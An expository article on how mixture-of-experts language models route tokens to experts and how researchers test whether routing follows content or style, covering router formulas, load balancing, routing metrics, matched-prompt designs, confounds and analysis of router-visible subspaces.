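# What expert routing in mixture-of-experts language models follows: content or style

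## How a model picks its experts, and what counts as content or style

A mixture-of-experts language model uses only a small part of its neural network to process each piece of text. Like most current language models, it is a transformer, a stack of layers that process text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words or punctuation marks). At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a vector of several thousand numbers that represents the token in its context. The layer first uses attention to mix in information from earlier tokens, then transforms each token's vector separately with a feed-forward network. In an ordinary, or "dense", transformer, each layer has one feed-forward network that processes all tokens. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them.

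This design reduces the computation needed for each token. The model card of *Kimi K3*, a large open-weight model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are used for any one token; a layer has 896 experts and runs 16 of them. The design also interests interpretability researchers, because anyone who has the weights can log which experts ran for which token. A researcher might then name an expert after the text it mostly runs on, such as "the medical expert" or "the code expert". Whether the log supports such names depends on how the model selects experts and on how medical text differs from other text apart from its subject.

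### From hidden state to expert output

Let $x$ be the hidden state that the router reads, $N$ the number of experts in the layer and $k$ the number that will run. The router has one vector $w_i$ for each expert, and its product with the hidden state is the router logit, the raw score of that expert for that token:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot x, \qquad i = 1, \dots, N$$

A softmax turns the logits into positive shares that sum to one:

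$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}$$

Top-k selection keeps the set $T$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores and drops the rest. The layer rescales the surviving shares so that they again sum to one, and uses them as weights on the outputs $E_i(x)$ of the selected experts:

$$g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

The layer then adds $y$ to the hidden state and passes the result on. The weighted sum follows the general form in the survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* by Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025). The rescaling is optional, but ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) explain in *Mixture-of-Experts* why many models include it. When the router spreads its shares widely, the top $k$ may add up to far less than one. Without rescaling, the token would then get a weak output merely because most of the probability fell on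 experts that did not run. The router in *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) applies the softmax to the selected logits only, which gives the same weights as rescaling.

In a layer with four experts and $k = 2$, a token might have logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The softmax gives shares of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. Experts 1 and 2 run, with rescaled weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is $0.73\,E_1(x) + 0.27\,E_2(x)$. If a small change of wording raises the third logit from 0.5 to 0.9, the same two experts run, but if it raises the logit to 1.1, expert 3 replaces expert 2. A record of selected experts therefore misses some shifts in the scores and makes others look abrupt, which is one reason some researchers work with the logits instead.

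An expert can also be selected without contributing much. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back* that a selected expert may return a vector close to zero, so they judge an expert's activity by the update it writes into the hidden state.

The router selects experts separately for each token at each layer, and nothing in the formulas refers to the text as a whole. Some routers also use information about the sequence or the document, but the most straightforward design, according to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), uses only the token's hidden state at that layer. Context still affects the choice, because attention has already mixed information from earlier tokens into that state. Since the router is a linear map, similar hidden states get similar experts, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) stress in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. The smaller of the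 two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, has 43 layers and selects 6 experts in each, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 25,800 selections.

"The expert for a topic" means an expert that, averaged over many tokens in a given layer, runs more often on texts about the topic than on others. The difference can be modest. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, identified groups of experts that held a disproportionate number of the neurons important to one domain. On fresh text, those experts' share of selections was 4 to 26 percentage points higher in their own domain than elsewhere, depending on the model, and the router still selected them for other domains.

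The first three mixture-of-experts layers in *DeepSeek-V4* have no learned router. A fixed hash function assigns experts based on the token's number in the vocabulary, so routing in these layers depends only on word identity, not context. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) compares small models trained on 100 billion tokens and reports a prediction loss of 2.060 for a dense model, 1.932 for one with hash routing, and 1.881 for one with a learned router that also runs a single expert per token. Hash routing therefore achieved about seven tenths of the learned router's improvement over the dense model. Word identity is thus a workable basis for dividing tokens among experts, though these results don't show how much a learned router relies on it.

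### Shared experts and load balancing

Two further features of the design affect what a routing log can show. Some models have shared experts, which run for every token whatever the router's scores. *DeepSeekMoE* introduced them in its architecture because tokens sent to different experts often need the same common knowledge, which several experts would otherwise learn in parallel. With shared experts $E^{\text{sh}}_s$, the new hidden state is

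$$x' = x + \sum_{s} E^{\text{sh}}_s(x) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

Shared experts always run, so their activation gives no information about the text, and the routing log doesn't capture the general work they do. Kimi K3 has two shared experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, and the DeepSeek-V4 models have one. Qwen3-235B-A22B, with 128 experts of which 8 run, has none. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), commonly used abilities form among its routed experts instead. In such a model, an expert that runs on almost everything may be doing the work of a shared expert.

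The other feature is load balancing. A router left to itself tends to collapse: it favours a few experts early in training, these improve because they get the practice, and the rest stay idle. The usual remedy adds a penalty to the training objective,

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the expert's average share in the softmax, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. An expert that is both busy and highly scored raises the sum, so training pushes its scores down.

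*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a more direct method. Each expert has a bias, which the training procedure lowers by a small step when the expert is overloaded and raises when it is underused. The bias affects only which experts are selected, and their weights still come from the original scores. DeepSeek-V3 computes those scores with a sigmoid, which maps each logit separately to a number between 0 and 1. The four logits above become 0.88, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.27. If expert 3 has been underused and now has a bias of 0.15, its total of 0.77 exceeds expert 2's 0.73, so experts 1 and 3 run. The selection changes because of how heavily the experts have been used, even though the text and the hidden state are the same.

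Balancing can discourage experts from specializing in topics. DeepSeek-V3 also has a weak penalty on imbalance within a single sequence. Since a sequence usually stays on one subject, spreading its tokens over all the experts makes it harder for one expert to handle the whole subject. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) make a similar argument about batches, the sets of text over which training computes the penalty. They argue that a small batch covers few subjects, so balancing it means scattering each subject over many experts. This argument is weaker for large batches. OLMoE, one of the models they study, trained on batches of four million tokens, which can cover many subjects.

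Their measurements do fit the view that each expert handles scattered subjects, though experts are somewhat more coherent than chance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into separately readable features, and took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection in a late layer. After sorting all features into about 50 clusters by meaning, they found that an expert's 20 fell into 11.3 clusters on average in the model gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. An expert devoted to one subject would have all 20 in one cluster, and random assignment would spread them over about 16.6.

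### The candidate signals

If a router often selects an expert for a certain group of texts, those texts may share several properties, any of which could be the signal the router follows. Here, content means what a text says or is about, and style means how it words that content. The finer signals are easiest to tell apart by varying a single sentence. The table uses "This system records every charge on the account", a statement about a bank's billing software. Each row changes one signal and keeps the others as close to the original as English allows.

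| Signal | What changes | The sentence after the change | Content or style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word identity | the written word, while its meaning stays | This system records every fee on the account. | neither |
| Word sense | the meaning of a word, while its spelling stays | This system records every charge on the battery. | content |
| Topic | the subject matter | This system records every goal in the match. | content |
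| Prompt category | the type of task or subject that labels the prompt | Write a Python function that records every charge on the account. | both |
| Language | the language | Ce système enregistre chaque débit sur le compte. | style |
| Dialect | the regional or social variety of one language | This system be recording every charge on the account. | style |
| Register | the variety suited to a situation, here chatty | So yeah, this system records every charge on the account. | style |
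| Stance | the position taken towards the content or request | This system does not record every charge on the account. | both |
| Trigger word | one particular word, suspected of changing the selection by its presence alone | The system records every charge on the account. | neither |
| Referent | the thing that the words point to | The same sentence, as a chatbot's answer to a question about itself. | content |

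Word identity counts as neither content nor style because both depend on it. Changing the register or dialect of a text always changes its words, and translation replaces nearly all of them, so an apparent effect of style may be an effect of vocabulary. Word sense is hard to isolate for the opposite reason, since the word stays the same but its context has to change. Giving "charge" its electrical meaning, for example, requires changing a nearby word such as "account" to "battery", which also changes the topic. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) deals with this by comparing pairs of sentences that use a word in the same sense with pairs that use it in different senses, since the context varies in both.

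The text alone doesn't show whether a word is a trigger. "This" is a trigger only if swapping it in and out changes which experts the model selects, wherever the word occurs and whatever it refers to. Of the signals in the table, only the referent can change while the wording of the sentence stays the same.

Some experts respond to a combination of properties. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts are neither specialists in broad domains nor simple token processors. One of their examples is an expert for closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language common in mathematics. Describing when that expert runs requires both word identity (the bracket) and format (LaTeX).

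### Where content and style run together

Prompt category causes the most trouble in practice because datasets usually come labeled with it. A coding prompt differs from a request for a story in topic, but also in format (indentation, brackets, line breaks), vocabulary and often length, and any of these could cause a difference in routing. The "domains" in published comparisons can be just as mixed. Zhou and colleagues use chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, which are a way of talking, two subjects, a natural language and a group of formal languages.

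Their results also indicate roughly how much format matters by itself. They scored each neuron inside the experts by the size of its contribution, weighted by the router's weight for that expert, and compared the top-scoring neurons of different samples. Samples with the same subject label and format shared 61% of these neurons in free generation and 67% in multiple choice, on average over six models. The overlap fell to 35% between a generation sample and a multiple-choice sample with the same label. The samples were matched by label, not by question, so some difference in content remains. The measure also compares neurons, and expert selection is only one factor in it. Even so, if multiple-choice mathematics and free-form medical answers use different experts, the difference may not be due to the subject.

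Stance is also hard to classify as content or style. Denying a statement changes its content, but refusing a request leaves the request's content the same and changes how the answer handles it. Chat models also often refuse in stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", so an expert that runs more often on refusals may be responding to the words "sorry" and "can't". Testing whether it responds to the refusal or to the wording requires refusals in unusual words ("That recipe stays out of this conversation") and harmless texts that contain the stock phrase, such as dialogue from a novel.

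Content and style are also easy to confuse in text about the model itself. The content of such text is its subject, the system that is processing it. Its style is often distinctive too: introspective, hesitant and in the first person. Either can occur without the other. "The model has 48 layers and outputs a probability for each token" is about the model but reads like a data sheet, while a wistful monologue by a thermostat has the introspective style but is not about the model. An expert that the router selects for the monologue but not for the data-sheet sentence follows style.

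A third possible explanation is that routing responds to a trigger word. The LessWrong post *moe routing distinguishes self referential from generic* compares prompts that contain "this system", "a system" and "your system". "This" and "your" can both refer to the model, while "a" does not. If routing follows the referent, prompts with "your" should be routed like those with "this"; if the word "this" is a trigger, they should be routed like those with "a". The post also compares "this paradox" with "a paradox" as a control, because "this paradox" contains the trigger word but doesn't refer to the model.

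Whether experts follow content or style has no clear general answer, because most labels contain some of each. Researchers can instead measure how much of expert selection each signal accounts for when the others stay fixed. The result still depends on what those other signals are, since a closing bracket may determine the expert in LaTeX but make no difference in a letter.

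## Matched prompts and measures of routing

To measure how much of expert selection a signal accounts for, researchers need texts that differ in little besides that signal and a metric for how much the routing of two texts differs. Neither the texts nor the metric is standardized. According to *MoE Routing Testbed*, the field lacks established metrics for expert specialization. Researchers use at least half a dozen, and these can produce different results for the same routing log.

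### Counting how often experts run

The most basic measure is selection frequency, the share of a text's tokens on which an expert runs. In a layer that runs 8 of 256 experts on each token, the average is 3.1%. A high frequency in one kind of text is not enough alone to show specialization, because an expert that runs on 12% of the tokens in legal texts may run on 12% of the tokens in every other kind of text too. Herbst and colleagues compare each expert with the average for its layer for a similar reason. Function words such as "the" and "of" dominate any sample of natural text, so they also dominate what an unspecialized expert processes. Selection frequency also does not account for the router's weights, so an expert that supplies most of a layer's output counts the same as one that adds very little.

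To compare whole texts, Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, combines the frequencies of all experts in all layers into a routing signature:

$$s_{\ell,e} = \frac{A_{\ell,e}}{\sum_{e'} A_{\ell,e'}}$$

Here $A_{\ell,e}$ is the number of times expert $e$ runs in layer $\ell$. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so its signatures have 1,024 entries. Avinash compares two signatures by computing their cosine similarity in each layer and averaging over the layers. The similarity in a layer is 1 when the two texts use its experts in the same proportions and 0 when they have no experts in common.

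Avinash describes the measure as robust to prompt length, because the division removes the total number of selections. But chance variation remains, and it is larger in short texts. If the router picked 8 of 64 experts at random for every token, two texts of $T$ tokens each would have an expected similarity of about $T/(T+7)$, which is 0.74 for 20 tokens and 0.97 for 200. Long texts would look alike even though nothing in them affected the routing. One of Avinash's two baselines addresses this by simulating random selection with the same number of selections in each layer. The other randomly reassigns the experts within each layer. The signatures also pool the prompt's tokens with 32 tokens that the model generates, so the signatures of two prompts may differ mainly because of the model's answers.

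Jensen–Shannon divergence is another way to compare two distributions over experts, $P$ and $Q$. It measures how far each lies from their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i + Q_i}{2}$$

The divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for texts that share no experts. If one text selects four experts at rates of 50, 30, 10 and 10%, and another selects them at 30, 50, 10 and 10%, the divergence is only 0.036, even though a fifth of the selections have moved from one expert to another. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports the square root instead, which would be 0.19 here. The square root is a true distance, so the value for two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances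 to a third, which makes the separations among several categories comparable.

The distributions can come from counts of selected experts or from the router's softmax shares. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the shares because counts gave sharper and more variable distributions. They average the shares over all the tokens of a sequence instead of using only the last token, because routing varies more from token to token than hidden states do. Shares reflect score changes that don't alter which experts are selected, but they also include experts that never ran. Routers also concentrate their shares more in later layers, so Bandarkar and colleagues adjust the divergence for routing entropy before they compare layers.

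A small sample is enough to raise the divergence. Herbst and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into as many as 5,000 clusters and measured the divergence between the mix of tokens each expert processed and the layer's overall mix. With 5,000 clusters, an expert that processed 500 tokens would miss at least nine tenths of the clusters even if the router had picked its tokens at random. The researchers therefore simulated a random draw of the same number of tokens for each expert and compared the real divergence with the simulated one.

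Averaging over a text also discards which expert each token went to. Suppose the router sends nouns to expert 1 and verbs to expert 2 in one text, and does the reverse in another. If nouns and verbs are equally common, the two texts have the same signature, so the divergence between them is 0.

### How widely the router spreads its choices

Routing entropy measures how evenly the experts share the work:

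$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of the expert shares is 0 when one expert has the whole share and $\log_2 N$ when all $N$ experts have equal shares. Dividing by $\log_2 N$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

Papers compute routing entropy in two ways. Bandarkar and colleagues compute the entropy of each token's softmax shares and then average over tokens. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) averages the selections over all tokens in a language and then computes the entropy of that average. If expert 1 has the whole share for one token and expert 2 has the whole share for the next, the first method gives 0 and the second gives 1 bit, the maximum for two experts. A router can therefore have high entropy by the second method either because it spreads each token over many experts or because it concentrates different tokens on different experts.

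Neither version shows which experts are used, so two texts that share no experts can have equal entropy. Entropy over a mixed corpus can also hide specialization. If code goes to one half of the experts and prose to the other half, and the two are equally common, overall use is perfectly even. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) reports a milder case in trained models, where use of the experts was balanced overall but differed clearly between domains.

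*DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of measures intended to separate expert specialization from load balancing. Its "routing specialization" score is the divergence between a domain's expert use and perfectly even use. This equals $\log N - H$, so the score rises as the entropy $H$ falls. For medical text it is 0.99 in Qwen3-235B-Thinking and 0.31 in DeepSeek-R1. An expert that ran constantly on all text would raise this score in every domain, so the score can't establish a preference for medicine. The "domain isolation" score is 1 minus a domain's average cosine similarity to the other domains, which makes it better suited to detecting such a preference. On this score the two models are closer, at 0.58 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking and 0.31 for DeepSeek-R1.

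### Logits and shared experts

The router-logit difference is an expert's average logit on one text minus its average on another. It detects changes too small to move an expert into the top k, but a change in the logits of an expert that stays far below the cut-off has no effect on the layer's output. Adding the same constant to all of a token's logits leaves the softmax shares unchanged, so researchers should subtract the layer's average logit before comparing texts. A balancing bias like DeepSeek-V3's can also override a difference in logits.

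For two individual tokens, the simplest comparison is the number of experts they share. Some overlap occurs by chance. If the router picked $k$ of $N$ experts at random for each token, any one expert selected for the second token would have a probability of $k/N$ of being among the first token's experts. With $k$ such experts, the expected overlap is $k^2/N$. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* corrects for this with a normalised score:

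$$\text{normalised overlap} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

When a model routes each token to 8 of 256 experts, the expected overlap between two tokens is 64/256 = 0.25 experts. Two tokens that share 5 experts therefore score (5 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25) = 4.75/7.75 = 0.61, close to the uncorrected 5/8. The correction matters more in models with few experts. Mixtral routes each token to 2 of 8 experts, so the expected overlap is 0.5, and two tokens that share one expert score 0.33 instead of 0.5. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters beyond chance.

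This baseline assumes that all experts are used equally often. If expert $i$ runs on a fraction $f_i$ of all tokens, the expected overlap between two unrelated tokens is $\sum_i f_i^2$, which is at least $k^2/N$. In an extreme case, 4 of the 256 experts run on every token and the router picks the other 4 evenly from the rest. Unrelated tokens then share 4.06 experts on average, and an overlap of 5 should score 0.24, not 0.61. This error affects comparisons between two conditions in the same model less, because it raises both scores.

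Bandarkar and colleagues use a related measure, Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared experts by the number that run for either token. If two tokens share 5 of their 8 experts, the similarity is 5/11, or 0.45. They applied it to 500 random pairs of tokens from each sequence to see how consistent routing was within a text. In both measures, replacing the highest-scoring expert has the same effect as replacing the eighth.

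### Matching the texts

Two texts match most closely when they differ by only one word. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* takes sentences such as "My last show was glorious!" and replaces "glorious" with either "splendid", which has an equivalent meaning, or "notable", which has a different one. Both substitutes are spelled differently from the original, so if "splendid" shares more experts with "glorious" than "notable" does, a repeated word can't be the reason. The study's other experiment keeps the same word but changes its sense.

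Attention brings in only earlier tokens, so replacing a word leaves the routing of the tokens before it unchanged, and including those tokens in an average dilutes the effect. At the replaced word, both the spelling and the meaning may differ. After it, the two versions contain the same words, so any difference in routing comes from the context.

The later words are only comparable if they are also at the same positions in both texts. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may treat "fee" as one token and "surcharge" as two, which shifts everything that follows. Token-matched pairs have equal token counts, which avoids this shift. Jeffrey Shorthill, the independent developer who wrote the LessWrong post on "this system", checked his pairs with the tested model's own tokenizer and padded any mismatch with a single token. Padding restores the positions but adds a second difference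 between the texts, so a substitute with the same number of tokens is better when one exists.

Parallel translations match content across whole texts. Bandarkar and colleagues compared English with 12 other languages in FLORES-200, a collection of the same passages in many languages. They averaged routing over each sequence because words in different languages do not correspond one to one, which makes overlap between individual tokens hard to compute. A translation keeps the topic and claims but changes the vocabulary, grammar, often the script and usually the number of tokens. Comparing translations can therefore isolate the effect of language as a whole, but not the effect of any one of these components.

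Routing during generation is also hard to compare, because two prompts soon lead to different answers that can't be matched word for word. Teacher forcing solves this by feeding the model a fixed continuation as if the model had generated it. A researcher can then log the routing of the same answer after two prompts, or of two chosen answers after the same prompt. However, the forced answer may be one the model would rarely generate, and its routing may differ from that of answers the model generates freely.

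Teacher forcing also doesn't match content by itself. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RA-MoE*, gave models the same tasks in English and in six other languages, collected the answers, and fed each answer back to log its routing. They were most interested in cases where the model solved the task in English but failed in the other language. The prompts were translations of each other, but the answers were not, so a difference in routing could come from the language or the mistake.

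### Crossing two signals

A crossed design varies two signals independently and includes every combination. The following figures are an invented example for one expert, with register and topic as the signals. Each cell gives the share of tokens on which the expert runs.

| Invented example | Tax | Cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 30% | 28% | 29% |
| Chatty | 12% | 10% | 11% |
| Average | 21% | 19% | |

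The effect of register is the difference between the row averages, 29 − 11 = 18 percentage points. The effect of topic is the difference between the column averages, 21 − 19 = 2 points. The interaction is (30 − 28) − (12 − 10) = 0, so the effect of topic doesn't depend on register. A researcher who had only formal tax texts and chatty cooking texts would see 30% against 10% and might call this a tax expert, although 18 of the 20 points come from register.

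The interaction matters when an expert responds to a combination, as the one for closing brackets in LaTeX does. Suppose an expert ran on 30% of tokens in formal tax texts and 10% in the other three cells. The averages would suggest that register and topic each have an effect of 10 points, but neither has any effect alone. The interaction, (30 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 20 points, shows that the expert responds specifically to formal tax texts.

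In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) varied both the task and the type of response, using coding and translation requests, each in a normal and a refusal-inducing version. In a separate test, they compared teacher-forced refusals with compliant answers to the same harmful request.

Crossing topic with register separates their effects from each other, but not from the effects of other variables. Formal texts still differ from chatty ones in vocabulary and sentence length, and two topics are a small sample of all topics. Matching the prompts helps with the first problem. If each tax question appears in both registers, the researcher can compare its two versions instead of two unrelated groups of texts.

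### Length and position

Shorthill found a confound in his own work. His first series of ten experiments tested whether more complex prompts lead to higher routing entropy. He used 168 prompts at 12 levels of complexity and averaged the entropy over all tokens of each prompt. In DeepSeek R1, entropy correlated with complexity at 0.84 ($p \approx 4 \times 10^{-45}$), and he found the same pattern in DeepSeek V3.1 and a Qwen model.

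Shorthill then found that the prompts' token count correlated with entropy at 0.88, slightly more strongly than complexity did. When he measured entropy at the last token of each prompt instead of averaging over all tokens, the correlation with complexity fell to 0.02. He concluded that the complexity effect had been an effect of length and declared all ten experiments invalid. The tiny p-value had only ruled out chance, and agreement among three models didn't rule out the effect of length, since the prompts for all three had the same flaw.

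His explanation is that entropy rises with a token's position in any prompt. Longer prompts have more late tokens, which raises their average entropy. For example, if entropy began at 0.80 and rose by 0.0005 with each token, a 100-token prompt would average about 0.825 and a 300-token prompt about 0.875, regardless of content.

The last-token result doesn't quite fit this explanation. If entropy rose steadily with position, it should be higher at the end of a long prompt than at the end of a short one. Final tokens may be unusual, perhaps because many are punctuation marks. A cleaner test would compare tokens at the same position in every prompt, or use simple and complex prompts of equal length. Still, Shorthill was right to withdraw the result whatever the mechanism, because length and complexity rose together in his prompts, so the data couldn't separate their effects. He designed his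 later token-matched pairs to avoid this problem.

Position could plausibly affect routing for other reasons. The router doesn't receive a token's position as a separate input, but attention can encode some information about it in the hidden state. *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers* (2025) studies how expert choices vary along a text. It reports that a classifier about as complex as a router could determine whether a token came from the first or second half of a sequence, but not whether its position was odd or even. This shows that a router could use a token's approximate position, but doesn't establish that trained routers do.

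The same study found that expert choices at nearby positions are more alike than random choices would be, so tokens from one text are not independent observations. Thirty pairs of prompts with 200 tokens each therefore provide thirty comparisons for a statistical test, not six thousand.

### Shared words and chat templates

Texts with the same topic or register also share vocabulary, so one way to rule out word identity as the cause of routing differences is to compare only words that occur in both texts of a pair. If "the" goes to different experts in formal and chatty texts, the word itself can't be the reason. The preceding words still differ, though, so this comparison doesn't show which part of the context is responsible.

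Chat templates can make the routing of different prompts look more alike than it is, because they add the same markers, and often the same instructions, to every prompt. If these shared tokens make up 60% of the input and are routed the same way in every prompt, a 20-point difference in an expert's frequency on the prompts' own tokens shrinks to 8 points overall. A researcher can keep the template in the input, since the model was trained with it, but exclude its tokens from the count.

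A fixed template can also ensure that the target word always follows the same phrase, whatever sentence it came from. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* asks the model to define the target word and supplies the beginning of the answer, up to and including that word. Models trained to reason before they answer get a different phrase that imitates the start of their reasoning, so the two kinds of model are harder to compare by absolute scores than by the differences within each kind.

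### Thousands of experts and tiny denominators

DeepSeek V3.1 has 58 mixture-of-experts layers with 256 experts each, or 14,848 experts in total. If a researcher tests each expert for a difference between two sets of texts at the usual 5% level, about 742 will pass even if there is no real difference. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0000034, too strict for small studies to reach. For example, a sign test checks only whether an expert runs more in the first or second text of each pair. The probability that all $n$ pairs agree by chance is $2/2^n$, so the test needs at least 20 pairs to get below the threshold. Another option is to find a candidate expert in one half of the texts and test only that expert in the other half.

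Ratios used to rank experts can also be unstable when the denominator is small. Lasy and colleagues divide a text type's share of an expert's tokens by its share of the whole corpus, so that 1 means no preference. Their ratio is limited because the corpus includes the text type itself. A type that makes up 5% of the corpus, for example, can't have a ratio above 20. There is no limit if the denominator comes from a separate control text. An expert that runs on 1 of 10,000 control tokens and 30 of 10,000 test tokens has a ratio of 30, and one more control token would halve it. If the expert never runs on the control text, the ratio is infinite.

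The top-k cut-off makes such ratios common. In another invented example, an expert runs when its logit exceeds 2, and its logits on the control text are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. It then runs on 0.13% of the tokens. If the test text raises the mean by 0.5, the expert runs on 2.3% of them, or 17 times as often. For a second expert whose logits have the same spread but a mean of 2, the same increase raises the frequency from 50% to 84%, a ratio of only 1.7.

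Bandarkar and colleagues instead rank experts by the difference in frequency. Their ranking would put the second expert far ahead, with a gain of 34 percentage points against 2. This favours experts that are already close to the cut-off. The logit difference is 0.5 for both experts, so a large ratio is hard to interpret without the expert's frequency on the control text, the number of control tokens and, if possible, the logits.

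## What the router reads in the hidden state

If two matched texts are routed differently, some difference between them reached the router. Because the router is a linear map, researchers can also work out from its weights which parts of the hidden state could have changed the expert selection.

Suppose a model encodes a property, such as legal subject matter, by adding a vector $a f$ to the hidden state, where $f$ is a direction and $a$ a strength. The property then changes expert $i$'s logit by

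$$\Delta z_i = a \,(w_i \cdot f)$$

The formula is the same whether $f$ stands for a topic, a verb tense or a chatty tone. A property leaves the experts' relative scores unchanged only if its direction has the same dot product with every expert's row, because shifting all logits equally doesn't change their ranking. A learned direction in a space of thousands of dimensions will rarely meet that condition exactly. We should therefore expect some correlation between routing and topic, syntax or style in any trained model, as Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) point out in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*. It is harder to determine how far a property moves the logits compared with the gaps between them.

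### The visible part and the blind part

Ye and colleagues split the hidden state into a part that the router can read and a part that it can't. Let $W$ be the router matrix, whose $N$ rows are the vectors $w_i$. Singular value decomposition writes it as a product of three matrices:

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span every direction found in the router's rows. $\Sigma$ holds the strength of the router's response to each of these directions, and $U$ distributes the responses over the experts. $V$ has at most $N$ columns. Projecting the hidden state onto them gives the router-visible part, and the remainder is the router-blind part:

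$$x_{\text{vis}} = V V^\top x, \qquad x_{\text{blind}} = x - V V^\top x$$

The proof that the blind part cannot affect selection takes one line. Because the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix, so

$$W x_{\text{blind}} = U \Sigma \left( V^\top x - V^\top V V^\top x \right) = U \Sigma \left( V^\top x - V^\top x \right) = 0$$

For example, suppose two experts have the router rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the hidden state is (3, 2, 9). The visible part is (3, 2, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 9). The logits are 3 and 2, and the third number has no effect on them even though it is the largest.

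The visible part can still contain changes that don't affect selection because they shift all logits equally. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) therefore subtracts the average row from every row before the decomposition. In all the models it evaluates, the resulting smaller state still gives exactly the same top-k set.

The proof covers only one layer's selection of experts. The selected experts process both the blind and visible parts, and information that is blind at one layer can become visible at the next, where the router has different weights. Ye and colleagues call the visible part "control" and the blind part "content", but they use "content" to mean whatever does not affect the router at that layer, not subject matter.

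The visible part is small. It has at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss-20b and 128 of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### What the probes found

Ye and colleagues applied the split to six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters, using about two million tokens of web text. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict each token's highest-scoring expert from one part of the hidden state.

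| Input to the probe | Accuracy for the expert at the same layer | Accuracy for the expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | about 99% | about 35% |
| Blind part | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The 99% mainly confirms that the probes work, since the visible part determines the logits. The blind part has no influence on selection at its own layer, yet a probe can predict the expert from it 67% of the time, because the two parts of a hidden state tend to vary together. So even if a property of the text predicts experts accurately, that doesn't prove the router uses that property.

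The drop in accuracy from 99% to 35% indicates that the next layer's router reads largely different directions. But Ye and colleagues go too far in saying that the visible part contains almost no information about the next layer's expert, because 35% is well above the 1 to 3% that random guessing would achieve with 32 to 128 equally used experts.

They also compared the visible parts of adjacent layers and found them much less alike than the blind parts, whose cosine similarity settled at 0.75 to 0.90. This contrast is weaker evidence, because the sizes of the two parts nearly guarantee it. If two routers each read 64 random directions out of 2,048, and the hidden state didn't change between them, the visible parts would have an expected similarity of about 64/2,048, or 0.03, and the blind parts about 0.97. The directions may also change in a regular way from layer to layer. *Evidence for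 Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* aligns the readable states of all layers in a shared space and models the step from layer to layer with a single linear map.

Another set of probes used only the 2% of dimensions with the largest average magnitude. Ye and colleagues report that these probes predicted the top expert with 38–78% accuracy, though their layer-by-layer results go down to 31% in GLM-4.5-Air. In OLMoE, probes using about 40 dimensions identified the top expert among 64 roughly half the time, compared with only a few percent for random sets of the same size. Router weights also tend to be larger on dimensions where the hidden state is large, with an average correlation of about 0.6. The trained probes show only that the high-magnitude dimensions predict routing, although Ye and colleagues describe them as causally sufficient to drive it. Showing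 sufficiency would require removing the other dimensions and running the router itself.

Wang and colleagues kept only the directions in which hidden states vary most and checked whether the router still chose the same experts. The top expert mostly stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens even when 1,200 of 2,048 directions remained. A few high-variance directions may determine the first choice, but the lower-ranked choices depend on directions with much less variance. An analysis of top-1 experts misses this dependence, although most of the experts that run for a token are lower-ranked.

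Ye and colleagues then tested whether the visible or the blind part carries more information about three surface features: the language of the text, the identity of the token (for the 100 most common tokens) and its position. The blind part carried more about each feature in all six models and at every layer. The gap was widest in the middle layers and narrower in the first and last layers. They conclude that these features do not drive expert selection in the middle layers.

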